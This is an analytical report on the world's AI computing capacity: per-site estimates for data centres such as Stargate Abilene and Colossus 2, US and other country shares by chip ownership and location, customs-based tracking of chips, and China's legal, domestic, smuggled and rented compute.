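The Abilene data centre in Texas has eight nearly identical buildings, which makes its growth easier to follow. Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building, with figures from 139 to 190 megawatts including cooling, and settled on 147. The developer, Crusoe, reported 103 megawatts of IT power per building, enough for about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips.

The number of buildings running was harder to establish. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reported that four of the eight were already in operation, but on 22 April 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 megawatts were running, or only two buildings. Epoch AI moved the start of the next two to May. The revised history in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* is:

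| Date | Buildings running | H100e | IT power | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 127,000 | 103 MW | Crusoe's announcement and satellite images |
| December 2025 | 2 | 255,000 | 206 MW | State construction filing and satellite images |
| May 2026 | 4 | 509,000 | 412 MW | Estimate based on Oracle's April statement |
| September 2026 | 6 | 764,000 | 618 MW | Oracle's earnings call |
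| November 2026 | 8 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | Estimate based on earlier building times |

Counting four buildings instead of two would have doubled the estimate of the site's compute for March 2026, a much larger error than the uncertainty about any one building's power. A quarter of the current total is provisional because Oracle gave no date for the final two buildings.

Abilene has about 1,240 H100e per megawatt of IT power. Epoch AI's earlier figure for March 2026 was only about 864 per megawatt, apparently because it included power for cooling. With cooling included, four buildings at 147 megawatts each total 588 megawatts, and 509,000 H100e divided by 588 is 866. The B200's specifications support the higher ratio. Each chip needs about 2,080 watts of IT power and counts as 2.53 H100e, which gives roughly 1,220 H100e per megawatt.

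The correction weakens one of the checks on CoreWeave's holdings. That check multiplied the company's 850 megawatts of IT power by the lower ratio; using the higher ratio gives 1.05 million H100e, far more than the main estimate of 781,000 in use. The main estimate still looks reasonable because CoreWeave has many older H100s, which provide only about 680 H100e per megawatt, but Abilene is no longer strong evidence for it.

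### Computing power per megawatt

A megawatt at Abilene provides 2.6 times as much computing power as one at Horinger, so shares of electricity can be a poor guide to shares of compute. Suppose a country had 20 per cent of the world's AI power capacity, all of it like Horinger, while everyone else's was like Abilene. Its share of compute would be:

(20 × 476) ÷ (20 × 476 + 80 × 1,240) = 8.8 per cent

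Compute per megawatt also varies among data centres that use American chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists 276,000 H100e on 340 megawatts, or only 812 per megawatt, because much of that site still uses H100s and H200s. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts, or 840 per megawatt, for a site with several generations of TPU. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects 3.6 million H100e on 1,400 megawatts, or about 2,590 per megawatt, for a second Stargate site 20 kilometres from Abilene, although nothing was running there in July 2026. A country that builds its data centres later can therefore get more compute from the same electricity.

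Power figures also depend on what they include. The 99 data centres Epoch AI tracks had 15.7 gigawatts of IT power capacity at the end of November 2026, or 20.4 gigawatts (30 per cent more) with cooling and other building loads. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, so a total based on electricity bills would be lower.

### The largest sites at the end of November 2026

The first five sites in the table are the largest by computing power that Epoch AI tracks. The figures for Google's Pryor site come from Epoch AI's data of three days earlier. The last three rows show the largest tracked site in Malaysia and the two in Inner Mongolia.

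The table uses an estimated world total of 36 million H100e in operation. Chip designers had sold about 31 million by mid-2026, and if sales kept growing at the same rate, the total reached 36 million by the end of August. Those chips would have been running by the end of November, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and operation.

| Site | Chip owner | Country | H100e | IT power | H100e per MW | Share of world total |
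|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | United States | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 1,180 | 4.1% |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | United States | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 1,240 | 2.8% |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | United States | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 790 | 2.3% |
| Prometheus | Meta | United States | 770,000 | 676 MW | 1,140 | 2.1% |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | United States | 769,000 | 636 MW | 1,210 | 2.1% |
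| Pryor (North) | Google | United States | 637,000 | under 473 MW | over 1,340 | 1.8% |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Unknown | Malaysia | 584,000 | 473 MW | 1,230 | 1.6% |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Possibly ByteDance | China | 123,000 | 221 MW | 560 | 0.3% |
| Horinger | Huawei | China | 81,000 | 170 MW | 480 | 0.2% |

New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but about 20 per cent less compute, because it uses Amazon's Trainium chips.

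The entries change quickly. On 27 November the tracker still listed Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100e and ranked New Carlisle first by power. By 30 November Epoch AI had added 363,000 H100e to Colossus 2, more than the whole of Colossus 1. SpaceXAI presumably didn't install all of that in three days, so most of the increase must be earlier construction that Epoch AI hadn't yet counted. The revision also reduces Horinger from 7 per cent of Colossus 2 to between 5 and 6 per cent, with no change at Horinger itself.

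Colossus 2 still looks fairly secure in first place. SpaceX's filing describes about 440,000 chips over three phases, or 1.11 million H100e, which is more than Abilene has with all eight buildings running. The third phase was still a plan in the filing, but Epoch AI found enough cooling and generating equipment on the site to conclude that SpaceXAI had completed it by June.

### How much of the world the tracker covers

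The database began with 13 American data centres, which held about 15 per cent of the world's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. *Largest AI Data Center* put coverage at 26 per cent at the end of March 2026, based on 5.2 million H100 equivalents at tracked sites and 20.2 million sold through 2025. By September, coverage had reached 44 per cent across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

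The latest estimate, for 3 December, is that the tracker covers 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The tracker could be missing between about a fifth and 70 per cent of the total. The central figure fits the world total used in the table. If 46 per cent of 36 million H100e are in the 99 tracked sites, those sites average about 1,050 H100e per megawatt, which is plausible for a mixture of older and newer chips.

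Coverage is still uneven. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* generally requires a site to reach about 100 megawatts of IT power when complete, although the threshold is lower outside the United States. Most of the sites must also have opened in 2024 or later. These rules favour companies that put their chips in a few huge new campuses over those with many smaller or older buildings.

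In the data Epoch AI published on 11 June 2026, Google's 13 operating sites add up to about 1.7 million H100e, and none has more than 310,000. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the data covered at most about a third of its compute. The same data covered nearly all of SpaceXAI's estimated compute, which is mainly at the two Colossus sites. Dividing the total in the data among owners would therefore greatly overstate SpaceXAI's compute relative to Google's.

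In the same June data, an entry called "TEST for cooling quantities" repeats Google Omaha's dates and figures exactly, so anyone who added up the rows would have counted 140,000 H100e twice.

Most tracked sites are in the United States, partly because American permits are easier to find. Estimating country shares from the tracker therefore also requires outside evidence, such as customs records.

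### Whether one owner dominates the largest clusters

The six largest sites in the table belong to six different companies. The top five together have only about 13 per cent of the world's compute, and Colossus 2 has 30 per cent of that. SpaceXAI's two sites, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, together have 1.75 million H100e, or 4.9 per cent of the world total.

The lead has also changed hands often. Since August 2024 the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months, and Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each held it. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 had the longest run, from September 2024 to June 2025. Amazon and Meta overtook each other several times in the first half of 2026 before Colossus 2 passed them both. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and SpaceXAI each own one of the five largest planned sites by IT power, most of which are due in 2028. Microsoft's Wisconsin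 campus would be the largest, at about 2,260 megawatts.

A large data centre isn't always one large cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. A site's H100e total is therefore an upper limit on the computing power a single training run there could use. At Colossus 2, the total is probably well above what any one organisation gets, since SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor.

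One company appears to dominate in a different list. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts Nvidia chips by owner or operator, using public disclosures up to 1 July 2026. It lists 460,904 Hopper chips in operation, of which 200,000, or 43 per cent, are in Colossus 1. The next largest deployment, Tesla's Cortex, has about 66,000.

That 43 per cent results from low coverage. Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hoppers outside China by October 2025, so the index includes only about one in nine, and Colossus 1 has at most 5 per cent of the total. Coverage is even lower for Blackwell, with about 120,000 chips listed as in operation, compared with 3 million shipped by October 2025. The index also lists Colossus 2 as 110,000 chips still being installed, but according to Epoch AI the first 110,000 had been running since October 2025 and another 330,000 had been added by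 mid-June.

Air Street Press separates deployed chips from those being installed or only announced, which prevents a large overcount. Of the roughly 2.07 million Grace-Blackwell chips (the GB200 and GB300) in its index, only 5 per cent were running and about 80 per cent had only been announced. A single project announced by the Saudi company HUMAIN accounts for up to 600,000 chips, so counting announcements as compute would put HUMAIN ahead of every operating site in the index.

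An undiscovered site could change the ranking, most plausibly in China, where permits are harder to obtain. But matching Colossus 2 with the chips Huawei uses at Horinger would take about 2,350 megawatts of IT power, even with every rack full. That is nearly twice the power of Colossus 2 and almost 14 times that of Horinger. The cooling equipment for such a site would be hard to hide from a satellite.

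## Dividing the total among countries

A country's share of the world's AI compute can mean the chips located there or the chips owned by companies headquartered there. Location is more useful for questions about electricity, land and local law, while headquarters are more useful for questions about who earns the profit and who decides where the next chips go.

The same choice affects counts of other parts of the AI industry. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 activities and products. It links companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine of these, but only one takes place in Switzerland. It links Vietnamese companies to one, while four take place in Vietnam, including the assembly and testing of chips for foreign firms.

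### How far the two counts differ

Epoch AI estimates that the five US hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding CoreWeave and xAI raises the share owned by companies headquartered in the US to 78 per cent, or about 15.6 million of the 20 million H100e sold. This is a minimum because some of the unidentified owners are also American.

American companies owned at most roughly 85 per cent of the total. Of the 3.3 million H100e with unidentified owners, about 1.3 million went to "sovereign AI" projects outside the United States, and smugglers took about 660,000 to China, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). If American companies owned all the rest, their total would have been about 16.9 million H100e.

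The share by location is lower. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States. For the first half of 2026 alone, the share was 78 per cent, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data. Together, these figures imply a share for the end of 2025, using world totals of 20 million H100e then and 31 million in mid-2026:

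(72% × 31 million − 78% × 11 million) ÷ 20 million = 69 per cent

This assumes that the 72 per cent figure covers chips up to mid-2026 and that the location data and sales data have similar world totals. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was about 75 per cent for the end of 2025, but it covered "frontier" capacity, which may include only the most advanced systems.

| Country | Share by owner's headquarters, end of 2025 | Share by location, end of 2025 |
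|---|---|---|
| United States | 78–85% | about 69% |
| China, including smuggled chips | 9–10% | 9–10% |
| All other countries | 5–13% | about 21% |

American companies therefore owned between 1.9 million and 3.2 million H100e more than the United States hosted. This difference equals the chips American companies had abroad minus the chips foreign companies had in the United States.

Richardson and colleagues' catalogue of data-centre projects gives a rough check. It attributes 48 per cent of investment outside the United States to American operators. Countries other than the United States and China hosted about 4.2 million H100e, and 48 per cent of that is 2 million. The agreement is only approximate, since the catalogue measures investment, not compute, but it suggests that the gap is real.

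### Following chips out of Taiwan

Epoch AI's location figures come from its AI Chip Imports explorer, which Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced in October 2026. According to Epoch AI, the explorer combines customs records worldwide with data on domestic production. Customs records are unusually useful for tracking AI chips because, as 何 explains, nearly all advanced ones are packaged in Taiwan. Chips used anywhere else therefore have to cross a border, where customs officials record their value and destination.

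Chips that a country makes for itself may never cross a border, so customs records miss them. China is the most important case, and Epoch AI's 10 per cent for China includes the chips it makes. The basic calculation for any country is:

chips located there = chips imported + chips made there − chips exported

All three quantities should count finished AI chips, including those already inside servers. In practice, customs records mix them with many other products.

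### Trade codes

Customs offices classify goods with the Harmonized System, an international list of six-digit product codes that each country can extend with more digits. None of the six-digit codes is specific to AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses code 854231, for processors and controllers, as a stand-in for AI chips. World imports under that code were $304 billion in 2023, but this total includes processors for phones, cars and household appliances.

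Under this code, the United States took only 4.9 per cent of world imports in 2023, while Hong Kong took 20.2 per cent. These shares are a poor guide to where AI compute is located, because many chips that enter Hong Kong are then re-exported. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* cites an estimate by the credit insurer Allianz Trade that AI-related goods make up 59 per cent of Hong Kong's exports.

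The United States' share of reported world chip imports is low because chips often arrive inside finished goods, such as phones and servers, which have different trade codes. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) puts the share at 3 per cent, and finds that these imports and domestic production together cover only half of the chips the country uses. Most of the rest come inside finished goods.

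A search for AI chips therefore has to include the trade codes for computers too. According to Consilium Law, the 25 per cent tariff that the United States put on advanced AI chips in January 2026 applies to three of these codes: 8471.50 (computer processing units), 8471.80 (other computer equipment) and 8473.30 (parts). The tariff also sets performance thresholds, which chips such as Nvidia's H200 meet, because the codes alone would include ordinary computers. Trade statistics don't record performance, so a researcher has to estimate what fraction of each code's value is AI hardware.

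The choice of trade database can also cause problems. BACI, a widely used database that reconciles countries' trade records, has no separate entry for Taiwan. World Trade Atlas (2026) notes that BACI puts Taiwan's trade under "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified". A researcher looking for Taiwan by name would find no exports, even though nearly all the chips come from there.

### Chips that stop in Mexico

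Chips often don't stay in the first country that imports them. Mexico exported $46.9 billion of servers to the United States in the first five months of 2026, according to Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub* (2026). Taiwan exported slightly more in that period, but Mexico has since overtaken it, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. Taiwanese manufacturers run much of this business, sending chips and other parts to their Mexican factories and shipping complete servers to the United States.

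Adding up every country's recorded imports would count some chips twice. Suppose Taiwan exports 100,000 AI chips: 55,000 to the United States, 35,000 to Mexico and 10,000 to Malaysia. If Mexican factories then put 34,000 of their chips into servers for American customers, both Mexico and the United States would record those 34,000 as imports.

| Country | Chips imported | Chips re-exported | Chips that stay | Share of recorded imports | Share of chips that stay |
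|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 89,000 | 0 | 89,000 | 66% | 89% |
| Mexico | 35,000 | 34,000 | 1,000 | 26% | 1% |
| Malaysia | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 7% | 10% |

The subtraction works for numbers of chips but not for dollars, because servers contain other expensive parts. At $37,000 per chip, Mexico's imports in this example would be worth $1.3 billion. If the finished servers cost $46,500 per chip, its exports would be worth $1.6 billion. Subtracting exports from imports would leave Mexico with minus $0.3 billion of AI chips. A researcher has to remove the value of the other parts from the exports first, or convert both imports and exports into numbers of chips.

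The US also exports goods for AI data centres. In *Trade in AI-Related Products* (2026), Waugh used a language model to identify the ten-digit US trade codes for products used to build and run these centres. Mexico and Taiwan accounted for about half of US trade in these products, and Mexico was important for exports as well as imports. Some American components presumably go to Mexico and return inside servers, so counting only US imports could include the same chip more than once.

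The two countries involved in a shipment may also record different amounts. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz considers this gap consistent with smuggling.

### From trade value to computing power

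The next step after subtracting re-exports is to convert the remaining value to H100e, using the same arithmetic as for sales. The result depends heavily on which chips were in the shipment. The table shows what $1 billion buys at the prices in Epoch AI's sales data, except for the GB200, whose price is the midpoint of SemiAnalysis' range for a complete rack.

| Chip | Price per chip | Chips for $1 billion | H100e for $1 billion |
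|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPUv7 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 192,000 |
| Nvidia GB200, in a rack | $46,500 | 21,500 | 54,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 12,500 |

The same customs value can represent 15 times as much compute in TPUs as in H20s. China bought H20s, while the United States has most of the TPUs, so a single conversion rate for the whole world would overstate China's share and understate the American one. Each country needs its own estimated mix of chips, based on company accounts, press reports and export rules, because customs records rarely show the mix. The TPU price is also the least certain of the four prices, because nobody outside Google knows what value it declares at the border.

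Applying these rates to the server trade gives a rough check on the American share. If Mexico's $46.9 billion of servers had all been GB200 racks, it would have contained about 2.5 million H100e. Taiwan sent slightly more, so the two countries together would have supplied just over 5 million in five months. The United States' 78 per cent of world compute for the same period would be about 7 million. Some of the servers must have been ordinary ones, which widens the gap, but TPUs and Trainium chips provide far more H100e per dollar, which narrows it. The customs figures are at least large enough to make the estimate believable.

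The explorer's percentages, like the sales totals, cover all the compute acquired since 2022, whether or not it is running. They match countries' shares of operational compute only if every country installs its chips at about the same speed.

### The American and Chinese shares

The American share is rising. It was about 69 per cent for all chips acquired up to the end of 2025 and 78 per cent for those acquired in the following six months. If the world's stock grows by another factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2027 and the United States keeps taking 78 per cent of new compute, its share of the total will rise from 72 to about 76 per cent.

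China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of the computing power, according to 何, who attributes the difference to weaker chips and export controls. The two percentages show how much weaker the average chip in China is than the average chip elsewhere:

(10 ÷ 18) ÷ (90 ÷ 82) = 0.51

The average AI chip in China thus has about half the rated speed of the average chip in the rest of the world.

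Pilz and colleagues' list of clusters gave the United States a similar share, about 75 per cent in March 2025. The two methods have different weaknesses, since the cluster list depends on what owners announce and the customs data depends on trade codes and prices. Their agreement makes it hard to believe that the true American share is as low as 50 per cent, but it doesn't show whether the share is nearer 70 or 80.

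Counting buildings gives the United States a much lower share. The Allianz Trade report described by Insurance Business counts 5,427 operational data centres there, 45 per cent of the world's total. If the country has 45 per cent of the buildings and 72 per cent of the AI compute, its average data centre has about three times as much AI compute as the average one elsewhere. Most data centres have little or no AI compute, so the difference probably comes from a few very large American sites.

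### The next largest countries

All countries other than the United States and China share the remaining 18 per cent of the compute, or about 5.6 million H100e by mid-2026. Together they have nearly twice as much as China, but none of them is known to have close to as much as China.

An older estimate put the European Union third, followed by Norway and Japan. The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI* attributes this ranking to Epoch AI. The ranking probably comes from the 2025 cluster list, since both give the United States 75 per cent. The European Union ranks third partly because it combines 27 countries. Norway's place could depend on one or two clusters, because the list covers so little of the world's compute.

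The ranking is also out of date. Pilz and colleagues found about 50,000 H100e in the European Union in March 2025. By November 2026, the DayOne campus in Johor, Malaysia, alone had about 584,000. This doesn't prove that Malaysia has overtaken the European Union, because European countries have added compute since 2025 and the cluster list missed most of what they already had. But the campus has 1.6 per cent of the world's operational compute, and about an eleventh of the compute outside the United States and China, so Malaysia is a strong candidate for third place if each European country counts separately.

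Other candidates are Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom, the main locations of Nvidia's sovereign AI customers in 2025. An equal split of that year's 1.3 million H100e would give each country about 260,000, less than half the capacity of the DayOne campus. These countries also have chips that belong to American cloud companies. A customer's location isn't always where the chips are, particularly in Singapore, where many companies run their purchasing for the rest of Asia.

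Saudi Arabia could join these candidates if the chips announced for HUMAIN's project arrive.

### Where compute can be rented

Some researchers count cloud regions instead of estimating quantities of compute. A cloud region is a group of nearby data centres that a cloud company offers as one location. The companies publish lists of their regions and the chips available in each, so anyone can check the count.

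In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins used this method to sort countries into those whose cloud regions offer chips suited to training, those with chips better suited to running finished models, and those with no public cloud AI chips. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu extended the method in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), which also considers the nationality of the cloud company and the chip designer. In 2025, the OECD published work on measuring the public cloud compute available in each country.

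These counts show whether a company or university that has to keep its data within national borders can rent an AI chip there. One small region is enough to make that possible. A country without any has to build its own cluster or send the work abroad.

Region counts are a poor measure of how much compute a country has, because a region with 1,000 AI chips counts the same as one with 100,000. They also leave out compute that the public can't rent, such as the chips Meta keeps for its own work and those at Abilene, which all go to OpenAI. The United States has most of these private sites, so its share of cloud regions is probably well below its share of compute.

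A listed chip may also be unavailable in practice. Cloud companies can sell out of a chip or reserve it for large customers, and a list of regions would not show this.

### What a host country can do with foreign-owned chips

Liu and Turobov point out that a government's options depend partly on whether an activity takes place on its territory or belongs to a company headquartered there, but that neither is enough to establish government control. A government that hosts a data centre full of foreign-owned chips can stop the work there much more easily than it can direct it.

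The host government can refuse building permits or a grid connection, tax the site, apply its data laws, and order inspections. In an emergency it can cut off the electricity. It can also set conditions before construction, such as reserving some of the computing for local universities. Its bargaining position is strongest then because the company, though still able to build elsewhere, has a reason to agree. Once the chips are in place, the company has more to lose, but the government has less to offer unless the company wants to expand.

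Using the chips against the owner's wishes is harder. The operator holds the passwords and encryption keys, often manages the machines from another country, and can erase its software and data. A government that seized the building would not get the models that had been running there. It would need engineers to set up the cluster again, then spare parts and software updates from suppliers that might refuse to deal with it.

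The hardware would also quickly become less important. Suppose Malaysia seized the DayOne campus, which has 1.6 per cent of the world's operational compute, and got every chip working. If world compute kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year and nobody sold Malaysia more chips, the campus would have 0.6 per cent of the total after one year and about 0.2 per cent after two. The seizure would also scare away the companies planning to build in Malaysia.

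Foreign governments' decisions can affect how much compute a country hosts, even if the host country does nothing. Chinese customers rent much of the capacity in Johor, Malaysia. In November 2026, Rike and Buchanan (2026) reported in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that the United States had closed a loophole that gave Chinese AI companies access to Nvidia chips, and that the next step was up to Congress and the president. If such a rule left a Malaysian data centre without tenants, Malaysia would still host the chips, but the owner might move them or find an American tenant.

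The United States is in a different position because it is both host and home government for most of its compute. At the end of 2025, countries other than the United States and China hosted about 21 per cent of the world's AI compute. Assuming American companies had almost nothing in China, at least 57 per cent of the world total (their 78 per cent share minus 21) was both located in the United States and owned by them, even if they also owned all the compute in those other countries.

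## Estimating China's compute when part of it is hidden

Published estimates put China's share of the world's AI compute at about 5, 10 or 15 per cent. They can all be roughly right because they count different chips. Epoch AI's estimate of just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025 covers the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies bought openly. Its 10 per cent estimate uses customs and production data and covers the chips located in China. The 15 per cent estimate comes from Pilz and colleagues' list of clusters. The newsletter ChinaTalk reached almost the same share, 14 per cent, by a different method that includes chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

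Chinese organisations obtain compute through four channels. The table shows roughly how much each had supplied by the end of 2025 and which of the published shares include it.

| Channel | H100e | In Epoch AI's 5%? | In Epoch AI's 10%? | In ChinaTalk's 14%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chips designed in China | 0.9 million | Huawei only | Yes | Yes |
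| Smuggled chips | 0.45–0.66 million | No | Probably | Yes |
| Chips rented abroad | about 1 million | No | No | Yes |

The cluster list doesn't fit neatly into the table. It includes all the clusters the researchers could find in China, however the chips got there, and China's share for March 2025 is 15 per cent when measured by 16-bit speed but below 11 per cent in H100e.

### Legal imports

The United States has tightened its export rules several times, and Nvidia has responded with new chips that complied with them. Chinese companies could buy the A100 until October 2022. Nvidia then sold them the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links to other chips. The United States restricted those in October 2023, and Nvidia then offered the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H200's calculating speed. In the supply-side half of ChinaTalk's *How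 Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria adds up the sales, mostly from Epoch AI's data.

| Chip | Main period of sale | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020–2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 2022–2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 2022–2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024–2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | 2020–2025 | 36,000 | 22,000 |
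| Total | | about 1,970,000 | about 460,000 |

The H20 makes up three quarters of these chips but less than half of their computing power. ChinaTalk's 90% confidence interval for the total is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e, and most of the uncertainty comes from the A100. Nvidia sold A100s worldwide, and Epoch AI can say only that Chinese customers probably bought 10 to 20 per cent of them. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's legal sales to China since 2022 at 400,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's count, which starts two years earlier, is about 440,000.

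The United States began requiring a licence for H20 sales to China in April 2025. It relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip, and sales ended.

Sales of the much faster H200 followed a similar course. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing applications to export it case by case. The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In mid-July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026), from the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, still described deliveries as negligible. The first chips arrived in August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops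 shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave no reason. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) adds that Nvidia excluded Chinese data-centre revenue from its next forecast.

At $25,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 H200s, each equivalent to one H100e. That is about a fifth of everything China had legally imported before 2026, but only 0.3 per cent of the world total in mid-2026. Some of these chips may be outside China. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each buyer's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Counting chips by location rather than by owner would therefore credit China with only some of them.

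The Institute for Progress estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 exports would have reduced that ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7, depending on how many chips Chinese companies wanted and how widely developers adopted 4-bit arithmetic. Actual licensed sales were far smaller than in that scenario.

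### Chips made in China

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese designers had supplied about 904,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei supplied 701,000 of these, from about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. Nine smaller designers supplied the other 204,000. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, supplied the most computing power of the nine, with about 470,000 chips worth 0.15 H100e each.

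Epoch AI's 5 per cent figure leaves out these smaller designers. Adding their 204,000 H100e to the "just over 1 million" that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese owners gives a little over 1.2 million. This agrees with Epoch AI's work on smuggling, which describes 300,000 H100e as roughly a quarter of what China had imported legally or made at home. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and domestic production add up to slightly more, 1.36 million.

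Huawei's output is growing, but from a low level. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, which matches the number the *Wall Street Journal* reported Huawei expected to ship. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 is 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the gap in computing power is far wider, with an estimated 880,000 H100e for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output of computing power is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and would be only 6 per cent at the ends of Epoch AI's intervals most favourable to Huawei.

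High-bandwidth memory currently limits Huawei's chip production. Epoch AI based its forecast on how many chips each source of memory could support. The last column below converts those chips to H100e, counting each Ascend 950 as 0.505 and each 910C as 0.77.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
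| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory | 430,000 | 331,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | about 870,000 |

Foreign memory supports about 43 per cent of the computing power Huawei will make in 2026. Much of that memory comes from the roughly 13 million stacks that Chinese companies stockpiled in late 2024, which Epoch AI expects to run out this year. The estimate of smuggled memory is speculative because it counts unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors as illegal sales, then converts the money to memory at $15 per gigabyte.

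Processors are also a constraint. Many of the processors in Huawei's 910C came from TSMC, which made about $500 million of wafers for Huawei through an intermediary that hid the real customer. Huawei now depends more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which can't buy the most advanced chip-making machines because of US controls. Larger pieces of silicon are more likely to contain a defect, which is probably why Huawei shrank the two processors in each chip from about 665 square millimetres apiece in the 910C to about 400 in the 950.

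Analysts disagree about how much this matters. James writes that domestic chips have already cornered the Chinese market, and Epoch AI agrees that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the leading source of computing power in China. But that market shrank when legal Nvidia sales stopped, so Huawei could win all of it and still be small. Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations and to link thousands of them into single systems. Epoch AI expects that if Huawei gets no foreign memory, limited Chinese production will keep its computing output at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories provided in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

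Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's also depends on the unit of measurement. Huawei's chips have relatively fast memory, so measuring by memory bandwidth raises the figure to 3.2 per cent in 2028, again assuming Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Software problems make the chips less useful. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Memory and software might double or halve the value of Huawei's chips for a particular job, but that is far too little to account for a 25-fold gap.

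### Following smuggled chips out and in

Smuggled chips are chips that people physically move into China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI estimates their number in two ways, one based on evidence of chips being diverted from the legitimate supply chain and the other on evidence of chips being resold in China. Nearly every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

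Epoch AI collected the allegations of diversion made in indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed.

| Alleged diversion | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | about 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| All other cases | about 27,000 | about 30,000 |
| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

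Two cases provide nearly 90 per cent of the total, and neither is settled. US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed it on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of it to China, though they also allege that most of the servers went there. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the hardware reached China.

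Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China or elsewhere, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, finds that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China. This makes it more plausible that the chips went there but doesn't establish where they are.

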